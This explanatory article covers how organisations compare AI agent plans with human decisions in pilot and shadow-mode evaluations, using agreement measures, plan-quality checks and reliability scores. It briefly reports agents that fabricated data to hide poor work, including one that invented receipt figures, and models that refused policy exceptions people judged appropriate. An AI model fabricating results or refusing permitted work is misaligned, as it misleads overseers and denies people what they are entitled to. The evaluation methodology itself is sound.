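# Comparing AI agent plans with human plans in pilot evaluations: agreement, plan quality and reliability

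## What a pilot evaluation of an agent compares

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing records and issuing refunds. A pilot evaluation is a limited trial, on real or realistic cases, that an organisation runs to decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval. Typically, the agent writes down what it would do, people handle the same cases in their usual way, and someone compares the agent's plans with what the people did. Hospitals test diagnostic software this way, and some guidance for companies now recommends the same for agents that answer customers or check invoices.

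A pilot evaluation can compare an agent with a human on a single decision, a plan, or the whole record of their work, and a match at one level doesn't rule out a difference at another.

### Actions, plans and trajectories

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as generally able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. It separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides how to proceed). A refund agent that can pay out at most $50 but chooses its own steps has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy.

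An action is a single use of a tool, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A plan is the sequence of steps that an agent or a person proposes to take to reach a goal, written before anyone carries it out. A trajectory is the sequence of actions actually taken. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, use "trajectory" more broadly to mean the complete record of an attempt, including the agent's reasoning and intermediate results. A trajectory can differ from the plan, and IMDA lists drift from an earlier plan among the risks of letting agents plan.

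*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a simulated support desk where an agent can take the right final action without following the procedure. The agent must check who the customer is, find the order, consult the policy that covers the item and establish that a refund is due before it pays the authorised amount. It must escalate any request that does not qualify, and its reply may assert only what the records support. Each step of a trajectory contains the agent's thought, its tool call and what the tool returned. The payment tool, like a real payment system, will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility. An agent that skips this check on a valid full-price order therefore still issues the right refund and sends the right reply. Its final action matches a careful employee's, and only the trajectory reveals the missing check. The same habit will cost money when a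 request is ineligible.

### Why compare an agent with people

An organisation deciding whether to give an agent access to its payment system needs evidence from its own cases, under its own rules. A good score on a public benchmark is not enough. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) point out that the same language model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them, so evaluating the model alone cannot justify either deployment. The most readily available evidence is usually the decisions of the organisation's employees.

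Those decisions also reflect knowledge that isn't in the written rules. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) gave language models roles such as a customer service agent at a shirt company whose policy is to accept returns only in original condition. The models were almost always far stricter than people, and refused exceptions that people thought appropriate. A test of whether the models followed the written policy would have counted this strictness as a success. Newer models may well behave differently.

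The other reason is scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. It recommends giving agents more autonomy only as they demonstrate reliability. Agents can demonstrate that reliability in a pilot.

### From past cases to wider autonomy

Organisations that follow this advice widen an agent's authority in steps. The number of steps varies. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists seven, including separate steps for simulation and for deliberate attacks. Usually, the agent works on old cases before live ones, and proposes actions before it takes any.

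**Tests on past cases.** The agent receives requests that people decided months ago, and testers compare its choices with the recorded ones. The survey recommends fixing variables such as random seeds, tool versions and the documents the agent can retrieve, so that a different result indicates a change in the agent. This method takes few resources and yields a choice on every archived case, along with known failures to rerun after each update. Testers can also use a sandbox with simulated tools to add situations missing from the archive and to see, without real consequences, whether the agent would delete records or transfer money.

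The archive's recorded decisions can be wrong, and an agent that looks them up may copy the mistakes. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models close-call refund, warranty and claim requests along with three similar past cases. When they switched the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" without changing the facts, approvals by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose by 39 percentage points. Three of the other six models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not.

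Archived data also goes out of date. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After corrections, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

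**Shadow mode.** Kwong and colleagues caught the failure in a silent trial, the medical term for what software teams call shadow mode. The agent receives live cases and records what it would do, while people do the work without seeing its output and software blocks its actions from taking effect. In an NHS evaluation of lung cancer detection, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and clinicians saw none of the system's results, so the results could not alter a patient's care or influence anyone's reading of the X-rays.

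The data is useful because the employee and the agent each choose without seeing the other's choice. If the employee had seen the agent's answer first, a match might only mean that the answer was persuasive. Each case also records the agent's trajectory as far as it could go. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, expect shadow mode to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems and needless escalations as well. Shadow mode cannot show the consequences of the agent's choices, since its messages are never sent and customers cannot reply to them.

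Terms for pilot evaluations are not standardized. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found wide differences in how medical researchers name and report silent trials, and no formal guidance on running them. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated software workflows, uses "staged" for proposals that people only preview and "shadow" for real changes to a disposable copy of the system. Readers of a pilot's results should check which arrangement its term refers to. GitHub recommends saving each prediction at the moment of decision instead of reconstructing it from logs, and recording whether a later correction came from a person or from another program. This advice applies to both arrangements.

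**Approval of every action.** At this stage the agent acts, but only after a person approves each action. Koch and Wellbrock's 90-day plan, a proposal for smaller companies that they have not tested in the field, runs a prototype in shadow mode on days 46 to 70 and this stage on days 71 to 85, with a go/no-go decision at the end. The reviewer sees the agent's proposal before judging it, so the reviewer's choice is no longer independent of the agent's. But the organisation gets data on approvals, rejections, edits, the time each one took, and the real outcomes of the actions that went ahead.

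The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or modify, is hard to interpret. A low one may mean an excellent agent or an inattentive reviewer, and IMDA suggests tracking response times alongside it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, nevertheless build a promotion rule on a close relative, the correction rate. For a window W of consecutive outputs,

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x),

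where c(x) is 1 if output x needed a human correction and 0 if it did not. The agent moves up a tier on one skill only if the rate has fallen since three windows earlier, lies below a set ceiling, and a person signs off. Where a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must clear that as well. Demotion needs no signature: the system takes autonomy away by itself when the correction rate climbs too high. Because careless reviewers also make few corrections, Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks on the reviewers.

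**Autonomy for low-risk actions.** At this stage, the organisation stops requiring approval for actions that do little harm or can be undone. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets its agents read logs and documentation freely but always requires approval before they submit a workflow. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a mine-dispatch prototype whose automatic mode covers only reversible actions that people have authorised beforehand. IMDA counts payments and sent messages as irreversible, so a refund agent at this stage might look up orders and draft replies on its own, while a person still releases the money. The organisation now collects data on outcomes (complaints, reversals, escalations and incidents). It no longer records what a person would have chosen in the same case, unless it has an employee decide a sample of cases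 without seeing the agent's choice.

**Wider autonomy.** At this stage, the agent may take more kinds of action, serve more users or reach more systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released two coding agents in October 2025 to its own employees only, for low-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. Other agencies come next, then contractors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale on which the user at the highest level is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The data at this stage come from monitoring and include rule violations and unusual patterns of tool use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends an automatic return to the earlier version if these spike. Some deployments stop well short of this level of autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* had moved no class of action to "autopilot",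 the highest of its three levels, by November 2026.

### A refund desk with 200 requests

In a hypothetical shadow-mode comparison, a retailer's refund desk receives 200 requests. An employee decides each one, and an agent independently decides the same request.

| | Employee approves | Employee refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Agent refuses | 14 | 6 | 20 |
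| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The agent and the employee make the same choice on 166 + 6 = 172 requests, an agreement rate of 86%. They also approve equally often, so a manager who looked only at the number of refunds would see no difference. But the agent would have paid 14 of the 20 requests that the employee refused. When both approve nine requests in ten, many of their choices match by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this.

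This agent would pass at least one published rule. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025) propose a deployment gate with a shadow phase, in which the person decides without seeing the system's choice. Any task on which the two disagree is marked as needing a human, and the system may be deployed if the share of remaining tasks reaches a target. They suggest a target of 0.8, and the refund agent scores 0.86. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an aggregate accuracy score can obscure a small but unacceptable set of errors. The 14 payments that an employee would have refused could be such a set, but the employee may have been wrong about some of them, so the counts alone are not enough to tell.

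### Agreement, plan quality and reliability

To settle the question, evaluators have to measure plan quality, which is whether a plan would work, respects the constraints, and uses time and resources well, regardless of what the employee did. At the refund desk, they would check the plans against the policy, including those for the 172 requests on which the agent and employee agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

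Reliability is a separate question of whether the agent would behave the same way on a second attempt, and whether it would perform as well after changes in wording or tools that shouldn't matter. In one of Yao and colleagues' test requests, an Airbnb guest wants money back for a five-night stay because the shower gave only about ten minutes of hot water at a time. With no past cases to consult, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six repeats. With a single run, whether a pilot recorded a match with the employee's decision would have depended on chance.

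*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The hot-water request scores 0, whichever decision was right. An agent that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1, so the number means little without the success rate beside it. (Another measure, pass^k, combines the two by asking for success in all of k attempts.)

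An agent can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' workflows aligned promisingly with the human ones, but their work was worse, and they often fabricated data to hide its deficiencies. A pilot that scored only how similar the workflows were would have missed these problems. Conversely, Anthropic describes an agent that failed a test as written because it had found a better solution for the user.

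People who design pilots fall into four groups. The first wants the agent to match what people do, the second would judge each plan on its merits, and the third puts reliability across runs and users ahead of average performance. The fourth would test the agent together with its human reviewers, because the organisation will use them together. The groups disagree on five questions: who is right when agent and expert disagree, whether an agent's choices on paper predict what it does when it acts, whether anyone can test varied users and changing goals in advance, how far to trust the people and models that judge plans, and how much evidence is enough to grant autonomy.

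## The case for matching what people do

The strongest reason to measure an agent against people is that their choices draw on knowledge nobody has written down. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) compared HemaGuide, an agent that recommends treatments for blood cancers, with a hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists who decide difficult cases together. With only treatment guidelines in flowchart form, HemaGuide matched the board on all five routine cases but only one of five advanced ones. When it also had a library of more than 2,000 past board discussions, a literature search and some extra context, it matched on four of the five advanced cases. The sample is small, and the past discussions weren't the only addition, but the specialists were evidently using something that the flowcharts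 left out.

The same thing happens in ordinary office work. One of the tasks in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* was to build a landing page for a company. Two of the three people who did it made a page that also worked on phones and tablets, though the instructions didn't ask for that. Every agent made a page for laptops only. Both versions would have passed a checklist drawn from the instructions.

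Human choices are also easy to obtain because the organisation has usually recorded them already, whereas someone would have to write and defend a standard for a good refund plan. This advantage is larger for decisions than for plans, because few archives record the steps an employee took to reach a decision. Researchers who want to compare whole workflows generally have to hire people and record their screens.

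Finally, running the agent in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its plans, allows the comparison without putting anyone at risk. It also prevents the agent's output from changing the outcomes that evaluators would later use to judge it. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent a death, for example, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites work by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which feedback of this kind could make a successful model appear to get worse.

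All this assumes that evaluators can tell when an agent's choice matches a person's, which is harder than it sounds.

### One request, six scores

Suppose a customer wants $40 back for a kettle that arrived damaged. The employee looks up the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, issues the refund with the reason code "damaged" and sends a reply. The agent does the same, except that it doesn't read the policy, enters the code "faulty" and words its reply differently. Six common measures would score this case as follows, from the finest to the coarsest.

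| Measure | What counts as a match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The same action with the same arguments (the values passed to the tool) | 2 of 5 actions, 40% |
| Next step | The same kind of action, given the employee's steps so far | 4 of 5 steps, 80% |
| Edit distance | One edit separates the two sequences, out of five positions | 80% |
| Matching steps | A step in either sequence with a counterpart in the other | 8 of 9 steps, 89% |
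| Order preservation | A matched step that keeps its place in the order | 4 of 4 steps, 100% |
| Goal | The same result sought | 100% |

Exact matching needs no judgement, and it suits arguments such as an order number or an amount of money, where any difference is a mistake. It is far too strict for a reply to a customer. Early benchmarks for web agents required an exact match with a recorded trajectory, but according to *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), that method does not scale to live websites, which keep changing.

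Matching the next step is a more lenient measure, but it resets the agent to the employee's position before every choice. In the kettle case, the agent gets credit for issuing the refund at the fourth step, just after the employee has read the policy, even though on its own it would have issued the refund without reading anything.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Here it is one, because the agent's plan omits the policy check. That omission lowers the agent's score by 20 points on edit distance and 11 on matching steps, but does not change its score on order or goals. If the manager is worried about the policy check, these last two measures, the coarsest, are no help.

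### Matching the steps of two plans

These measures work on logged actions, which have standard names. Steps in written plans don't have standard names, so somebody has to decide when two differently worded steps mean the same thing. Aghzal, Stein and Yao used 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had already marked the points any successful attempt must pass through. A language model turned these points into short human reference plans, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A model then used two decision trees to compare each reference plan with an agent's plan.

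The first tree takes each human step in turn:

1. If exactly one agent step has the same intent, the human step is a *perfect match*.
2. If not, and an agent step covers only part of it, it is *partial*.
3. If not, and several agent steps together cover it, it is *decomposed*.
4. Otherwise it is *missing*.

The second tree classifies each agent step as *unmatched* if it doesn't correspond to any human step in any of these ways. Both trees are necessary because a plan can leave out steps a person would take and can also add steps that no person would bother with.

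In one of their examples, a human step limited a search to Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, and the agent filtered only for cars from before 2015, which was a partial match. In another, the human step added the highest-rated activity to a wish list. The agent planned to find and open the activity before saving it, so the step was decomposed. An agent looking for a video game guide planned a second search in case the first failed, a step that matched nothing in the human plan.

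When GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, wrote plans in ordinary language, 60.6% of human steps had a perfect match in its plans, 29.5% were decomposed (split into smaller steps), 5.7% had a partial match and 4.2% were missing. Of the agent's own steps, 29.4% matched no human step. The agent mostly had the right idea but wrote too much, averaging 5.5 steps per plan against 3.0 in the human plans. Its agreement with people is 61% if only perfect matches count and 90% if decomposed steps count too. Either figure is defensible, though vendors will presumably prefer to report the higher one.

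The model's plans matched human plans more closely when it had to write them in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies what must be true before and after each step. Perfect matches rose to 67.7% and unmatched steps fell to 15.4%.

Plans that match human ones less closely can work better, which is awkward for anyone who wants to maximise the match. When a plan failed, the agent could revise it after seeing how the website behaved. The revised plans matched the human ones less well (perfect matches fell to 56.1% in ordinary language and 59.0% in PDDL), but the agent completed more of its subgoals and more of the tasks. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because an agent that kept its original plan had to list only the steps still to be done, so finished steps could count as missing. Still, the agent had learned something about the website that the reference plan did not contain,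 and a match rate does not count that as an improvement.

### Aligning 48 workers with four agent systems

A recording of someone working contains hundreds of steps, compared with a handful in a plan. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* compares such recordings of people and AI agents. The researchers hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks, 48 people in all, and let them use whatever software they liked. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, to Manus, and to the open-source agent OpenHands with two models. The human recordings averaged 981 actions, even after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes, while the agents' averaged 34.

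To make these comparable, the researchers did the following:

1. Software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for instance from a browser to a code editor. It detected this from the pixel differences between consecutive screenshots.
2. A language model merged neighbouring pieces with the same purpose. Adjusting column widths, bolding a header and adding borders became a single step of formatting a data sheet.
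3. The model described the goal of each step and arranged the steps in a hierarchy, with fine steps nested inside broad ones.
4. For each pair of workflows, the model matched the broad steps, and the researchers corrected its matches by hand.

Their main result was that 83.0% of all steps in the human and agent workflows had a match, and 99.8% of the matched steps kept their order.

The 83.0% match is the average of the rates for five kinds of work: 90.0% for engineering, 88.0% for computation, 84.5% for data analysis, 80.3% for writing and 72.1% for design. The researchers treated 50% as the level of chance, and design was the only kind of work where the match was not significantly above it. In another breakdown, the match was 74.6% across all pairs of a person and an agent, compared with 83.5% for pairs of people. It was 84.4% between agents that reached the end of the task and people who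 worked without AI. Much of the gap between agents and people therefore comes from agents that got stuck.

The similarity mostly disappears one level down in the hierarchy. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people used Excel and PowerPoint. The finer steps matched 34.9% of the time when the person had also used code and 7.1% of the time when the person had not.

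The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, even though their workflows were so similar. The method of labelling steps helps to explain this. One agent that was supposed to take figures from receipts made them up and exported them to a spreadsheet. The label for that step was "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", which could also describe a step that really extracted the data. The labels often repeated the user's instruction, so matching labels may mean only that the agent and the person received the same instruction.

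### Similar goals, different keystrokes

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, made the choice of level into the object of study. They analysed recordings of 30 computer tasks performed by eight sighted people, eight blind people who used screen readers, and an agent in two set-ups, one with a mouse and keyboard and one with a screen reader. They labelled every recording at four levels:

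- *Operations* are raw inputs, such as a click or a keypress.
- *Functions and consequences* describe what an input does in the interface, such as selecting a button and thereby closing a dialog box.
- *Methods* are short procedures, such as searching or editing.
- *Goals* are outcomes, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF.

Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S are different operations that achieve the same thing, and the higher levels are meant to capture this. One measure, which works much like edit distance, aligns two sequences by rewarding identical labels and penalising mismatches and gaps, then reports the share of positions that agree. Another, pattern similarity, ignores the overall order and compares how often each run of one, two or three consecutive labels occurs, giving a score from 0 to 100.

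| Level | Agent compared with sighted people | Sighted people compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Methods | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The agent was half as similar to people in its operations as they were to one another, but almost as similar in its methods. The gap was smaller for methods both because the agent resembled people more and because people resembled one another less.

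A high score at a low level can also be trivial. The agent with the screen reader scored 88.7 against blind users on operations, close to the 93.8 among the blind users themselves, largely because all of them were pressing keys. The agent used 102 different keystrokes and shortcuts, while the eight people together used 225. Similarity does not always rise at coarser levels, either. In 7 of the 30 tasks, sighted and blind people's methods were less alike than their operations. On one task, similarity fell from 82.3 for operations to 42.1 for methods, because the sighted people also dismissed windows and verified their work.

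In 96.7% of its recordings, the mouse-and-keyboard agent had the same final goal as most people. Both versions of the agent often left out side goals that people pursue, such as looking for help or closing windows they no longer need. Whether this matters depends on the job. Leaving a browser tab open is usually harmless, but in an accounts department the side goals might include checking with a colleague.

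These levels are based on a language model's labels, which are imperfect. Its method labels agreed with hand annotation on about 80% of actions, and most of the errors were about where one method stopped and the next began. These errors are too small to account for a jump from 42.8 to 73.5.

An agreement rate means little unless readers know what was compared. "The agent agrees with our staff 85% of the time" could refer to clicks, steps, decisions or goals, and the same agent could score 40% on one of these and 100% on another. A pilot report should give the level of comparison, the rule for what counts as a match, and the options the agent had.

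### Agreement beyond chance

The refund desk from the previous section has a clear level, the decision to approve or refuse. The agent and the employee agreed on 172 of 200 requests, or 86%, and each approved 180. Cohen's kappa corrects that agreement for chance as follows:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each party chose at random with its own usual frequencies. Two parties who each approve 90% of requests would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So p_e is 82%, and

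κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 0.22.

Chance alone would produce 164 matches out of 200 requests. The agent could have added up to 36 more by telling good requests from bad ones, but it added 8.

An agent that approved every request would agree with the employee on 180 of them, or 90%, which is more often than the real agent did. But it would also pay out on all 20 requests that the employee refused, and its kappa would be zero.

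Kappa has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends heavily on how common each choice is. At a desk that refuses half of its requests, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Comparing kappas between two desks with different refusal rates can therefore mislead. Kappa also treats a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal as equally bad. It's best to publish it alongside the full table of four counts, which takes up very little room. (Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to more than two judges and to cases that some of them skipped.)

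A common convention calls a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one of 0.22 only "fair". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues used that convention for their two annotators, who reached 0.79. How often two of a company's own employees agree is a much better yardstick for deciding what an agent may do with the company's money.

### Why agreement between people is the ceiling

Suppose a second employee independently decides the same 200 requests, also approves 180 of them, and agrees with the first employee on 88%. The kappa between the two employees is then 0.33, and the agent's 0.22 is not far below it. If the employees agree on 96%, their kappa is 0.78, and the agent's is far lower. The agent's results are the same in both cases, but in the first, more of the disagreement comes from the requests themselves, which may be close calls that competent people decide differently. An agent cannot agree with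 both employees when they contradict each other, so it makes no sense to require more agreement from it than the employees reach with each other.

An agent can score somewhat above this ceiling. If each employee makes the desk's usual choice 95% of the time and slips independently the rest of the time, two employees will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of requests. An agent that always makes the usual choice will agree with each of them on 95%. To do better still, it would have to predict each person's slips. Agreement above the ceiling therefore isn't worth pursuing.

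Most pilots lack the data to calculate a ceiling on agreement, because only one person handles each case. Having a second employee decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision would provide that data for modest extra work. The workflow studies could report human baselines only because several people did every task.

The need is especially clear in medicine. In a simulated exercise with 30 complex cases, Zoller and colleagues found that resident physicians working without the agent matched the tumour board about 60% of the time. The residents were trainees compared with a panel of specialists, so 60% is not the most a board could achieve. But the result suggests that it would be misleading to judge an agent against perfect agreement. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) suggests that, where experts differ, the reference be built from the consensus of several pathologists, additional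 laboratory tests, or the patient's later outcome if it is known.

The people whose work serves as the reference may be using AI themselves. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, about a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who worked without AI matched one another on 84.0% of steps. Those who used AI for particular steps matched the people working without it on 76.8%, and those who handed over the whole task matched them on only 40.3%, since they spent their time reviewing and debugging. A company whose employees already paste requests into a chatbot may therefore be comparing one language model with another. A pilot should at least record which employees do this.

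### When every disagreement counts as a failure

The AI Autonomy Coefficient bases a rule for deployment on agreement with people. Mairittha and colleagues designed it to address the abuse of selling products as AI when hidden workers do most of the job. The coefficient α is the share of all decisions that the AI makes alone. They regard any supposed AI product with an α below 0.5 as disguised human labour.

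Their algorithm estimates α three times. On archived test data, α is the share of decisions on which the model's confidence exceeds a set threshold. In shadow mode, it is the share of tasks left after the algorithm labels every disagreement "Human-Required", the test that the refund agent passed with 0.86. If either figure falls short of the target, the developers must rework the system and start again. After deployment, the organisation keeps monitoring α and retrains the system if α stays too low. The evidence is a single case study, in which an existing product had an α of 0.38. Its successor began at 0.45, failed the test, and passed with 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. Mairittha and colleagues accept that one case cannot show that the method works generally, and that medicine or aviation may need a stricter standard.

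The shadow-mode figure, α_shadow, is the raw agreement rate, so it includes agreement that occurs by chance. The refund agent that approves everything would score 0.90, above the suggested target of 0.8.

Another assumption is that a task needs a human when the agent and people disagree about it. HemaGuide's silent trial allows a rough test of this. For one month, the agent produced a recommendation the day before each tumour board met, and the board decided without seeing it. Of 92 consecutive cases, 64 met the criteria for inclusion. Two haematologists scored each recommendation out of 10 against the board's decision, with up to 4 points for the choice of drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment, and 4 for dosing and fitting the risks to the patient. A score of 8 or more counted as agreement. HemaGuide agreed with the board on 53 of the 64 cases, so α_shadow is 0.83.

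The algorithm would label the other 11 cases "Human-Required". In 4 of them (36.4%), HemaGuide had chosen a different regimen that was still consistent with the guidelines. Accepting those four would raise the figure to 57 out of 64, or 0.89. In a larger test on 555 cases from a hospital in Munich, 57.3% of disagreements were alternatives of this kind. A treatment can be consistent with the guidelines and still be wrong for a particular patient, and the board may have had good reasons for its choice. Even so, a rule that counts all such cases as failures measures agreement with the board as well as competence.

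Treating every disagreement as an agent failure can be defended as a safety measure, because counting too many failures only delays deployment, which is often the less harmful mistake. That defence does not extend to treating every agreement as a success, which passes every case in which the agent and the person made the same error. The algorithm also labels a task only after a person has decided it, so it cannot identify which future requests should go to a person. To do that, an organisation would have to find out what the disagreements have in common.

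### What reviews of silent trials have found

Medicine has more experience than any office with running AI alongside people who can't see its output, but its record is uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tikhomirov and colleagues, searched three databases for trials published between 2015 and 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 qualified. The trials used inconsistent terms and reported very different things. The overwhelming majority gave technical scores such as AUC and precision. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against the clinical facts of the cases it had just processed, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The trials also reported relatively little about how staff would use the system.

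Tikhomirov was blunter in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), saying that some of the trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which examined 18 studies of clinical AI after development, gives reasons to distrust a single overall score. In one study, the data changed in clinically meaningful ways, but aggregate performance didn't obviously fall. In another, a model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its probability estimates became less accurate.

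The chest X-ray evaluation in Greater Manchester, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, shows why trials skip the clinical check. Its shadow phase covered 13,802 X-rays, and finding out which of those patients had cancer would have taken a lot of work. The researchers instead assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer and measured the system's sensitivity on a separate group of 1,282 confirmed cases. They estimated that the system correctly left 79.1% of the cancer-free patients unprioritised, and this figure barely changed when they varied the assumed rate between 0.5% and 2%. This was a sensible shortcut for setting priorities, but it could not identify which patients in the shadow phase had cancers that the system missed.

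Silent trials still lack guidelines, and a collaboration called CANAIRI is writing them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) make the collaboration's case for evaluating medical AI locally in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. McCradden, who leads the project, told Adelaide University that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, and that she would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine.

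Better guidance would not remove the limits of the design. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent deployment can test accuracy, speed and compatibility with a hospital's data, but can't directly establish whether the system would reduce pathologists' workload. *AI as an intervention* (2025) proposes that silent trials measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that ultimately matters. For a refund desk, that might mean checking whether the kettle was damaged as well as what the employee decided.

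## The case for judging each plan on its merits

Suppose the kettle really was damaged, but the employee misread the date on the order and refused the refund. An agent that approves the refund loses a point for disagreeing with the employee, while an agent that makes the same mistake gains one. People who favor judging plans on their merits want evaluators to measure each plan's quality directly, regardless of who wrote it.

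Many tasks also have several good plans. In the 1970s, ten prescribers, one of them a computer program called MYCIN, planned treatment for the same ten patients with meningitis. Together they proposed an average of 4.2 different treatments per patient, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers. If evaluators had used one prescriber's plans as the reference, they would have marked many reasonable treatments as wrong. Agreement with a reference also can't show that an agent planned better than the person who set it.

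The drawback is that someone has to define a good plan. How exactly they can do this depends on the task.

### Preconditions, goals and costs

The most exact definitions come from automated planning, a branch of AI that long predates language models. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal, a set of possible actions, and a metric to minimize, such as time or money. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls a plan *sound* if every step is executable, *valid* if it also reaches the goal, and *optimal* if it reaches the goal with the lowest possible value of the metric.

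Software can check all of this. The standard tool, VAL, takes the actions in order and tests whether each one's preconditions hold at that point, then tests whether the final state satisfies the goal. Its verdict is a yes or a no. For an invalid plan, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains, VAL also identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. Cost is a separate measurement. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) uses the optimality gap,

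gap = (C − C*) / C*,

where C is the cost of the plan and C* is the lowest possible cost.

A delivery problem in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues) shows how a plan can pass the first check and do badly on the second. A driver at a depot must take meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. The drive takes 10 minutes between the depot and the grocer, 15 between the grocer and the butcher, and 20 between the depot and the butcher. The last of these routes crosses a bridge that only small trucks may use. The meat spoils if it goes unrefrigerated for more than 21 minutes.

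| Truck | Route | Result | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, refrigerated | Grocer, then butcher | Valid | 25 minutes |
| Small, refrigerated | Butcher, then grocer | Valid | 35 minutes |
| Small, unrefrigerated | Grocer, then butcher | Invalid: the meat spoils | 25 minutes |
| Large, unrefrigerated | Butcher, then grocer | Invalid: the truck is too heavy for the bridge | 35 minutes |

The plan in the second row is valid but poor. Every step is possible and both packages arrive, so VAL would accept it, but the driver spends 10 minutes longer on the road than the 25 necessary, a gap of 40%. Evaluators who counted steps instead of minutes would miss this gap, because both valid plans have seven steps (two loadings, boarding, two drives and two deliveries). The metric has to measure what the organisation wants to minimise, which in this example is driving time.

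The quality of a plan also depends on the resources available to the planner. If the only truck available were small and unrefrigerated, the driver would have to visit the butcher first, and the 35-minute route would be the best one.

Language models write both invalid plans and valid but poor ones. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans written by models with plans found by a search algorithm. After one attempt at repair, 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. Even on the tasks where the models never produced an invalid plan, the search algorithm did 9.8 percentage points better, though this figure is only descriptive because those tasks were not a random sample. The largest gap was on tasks where one step depended on the effects of another. Much of it came from plans that passed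 validation but had extra steps or steps in the wrong order.

Models vary widely in how often they produce valid plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four models ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases, on problems that needed only 2 to 30 actions. It recommends validators that block impossible actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), as its title indicates, finds the strongest models comparable to specialised planning software.

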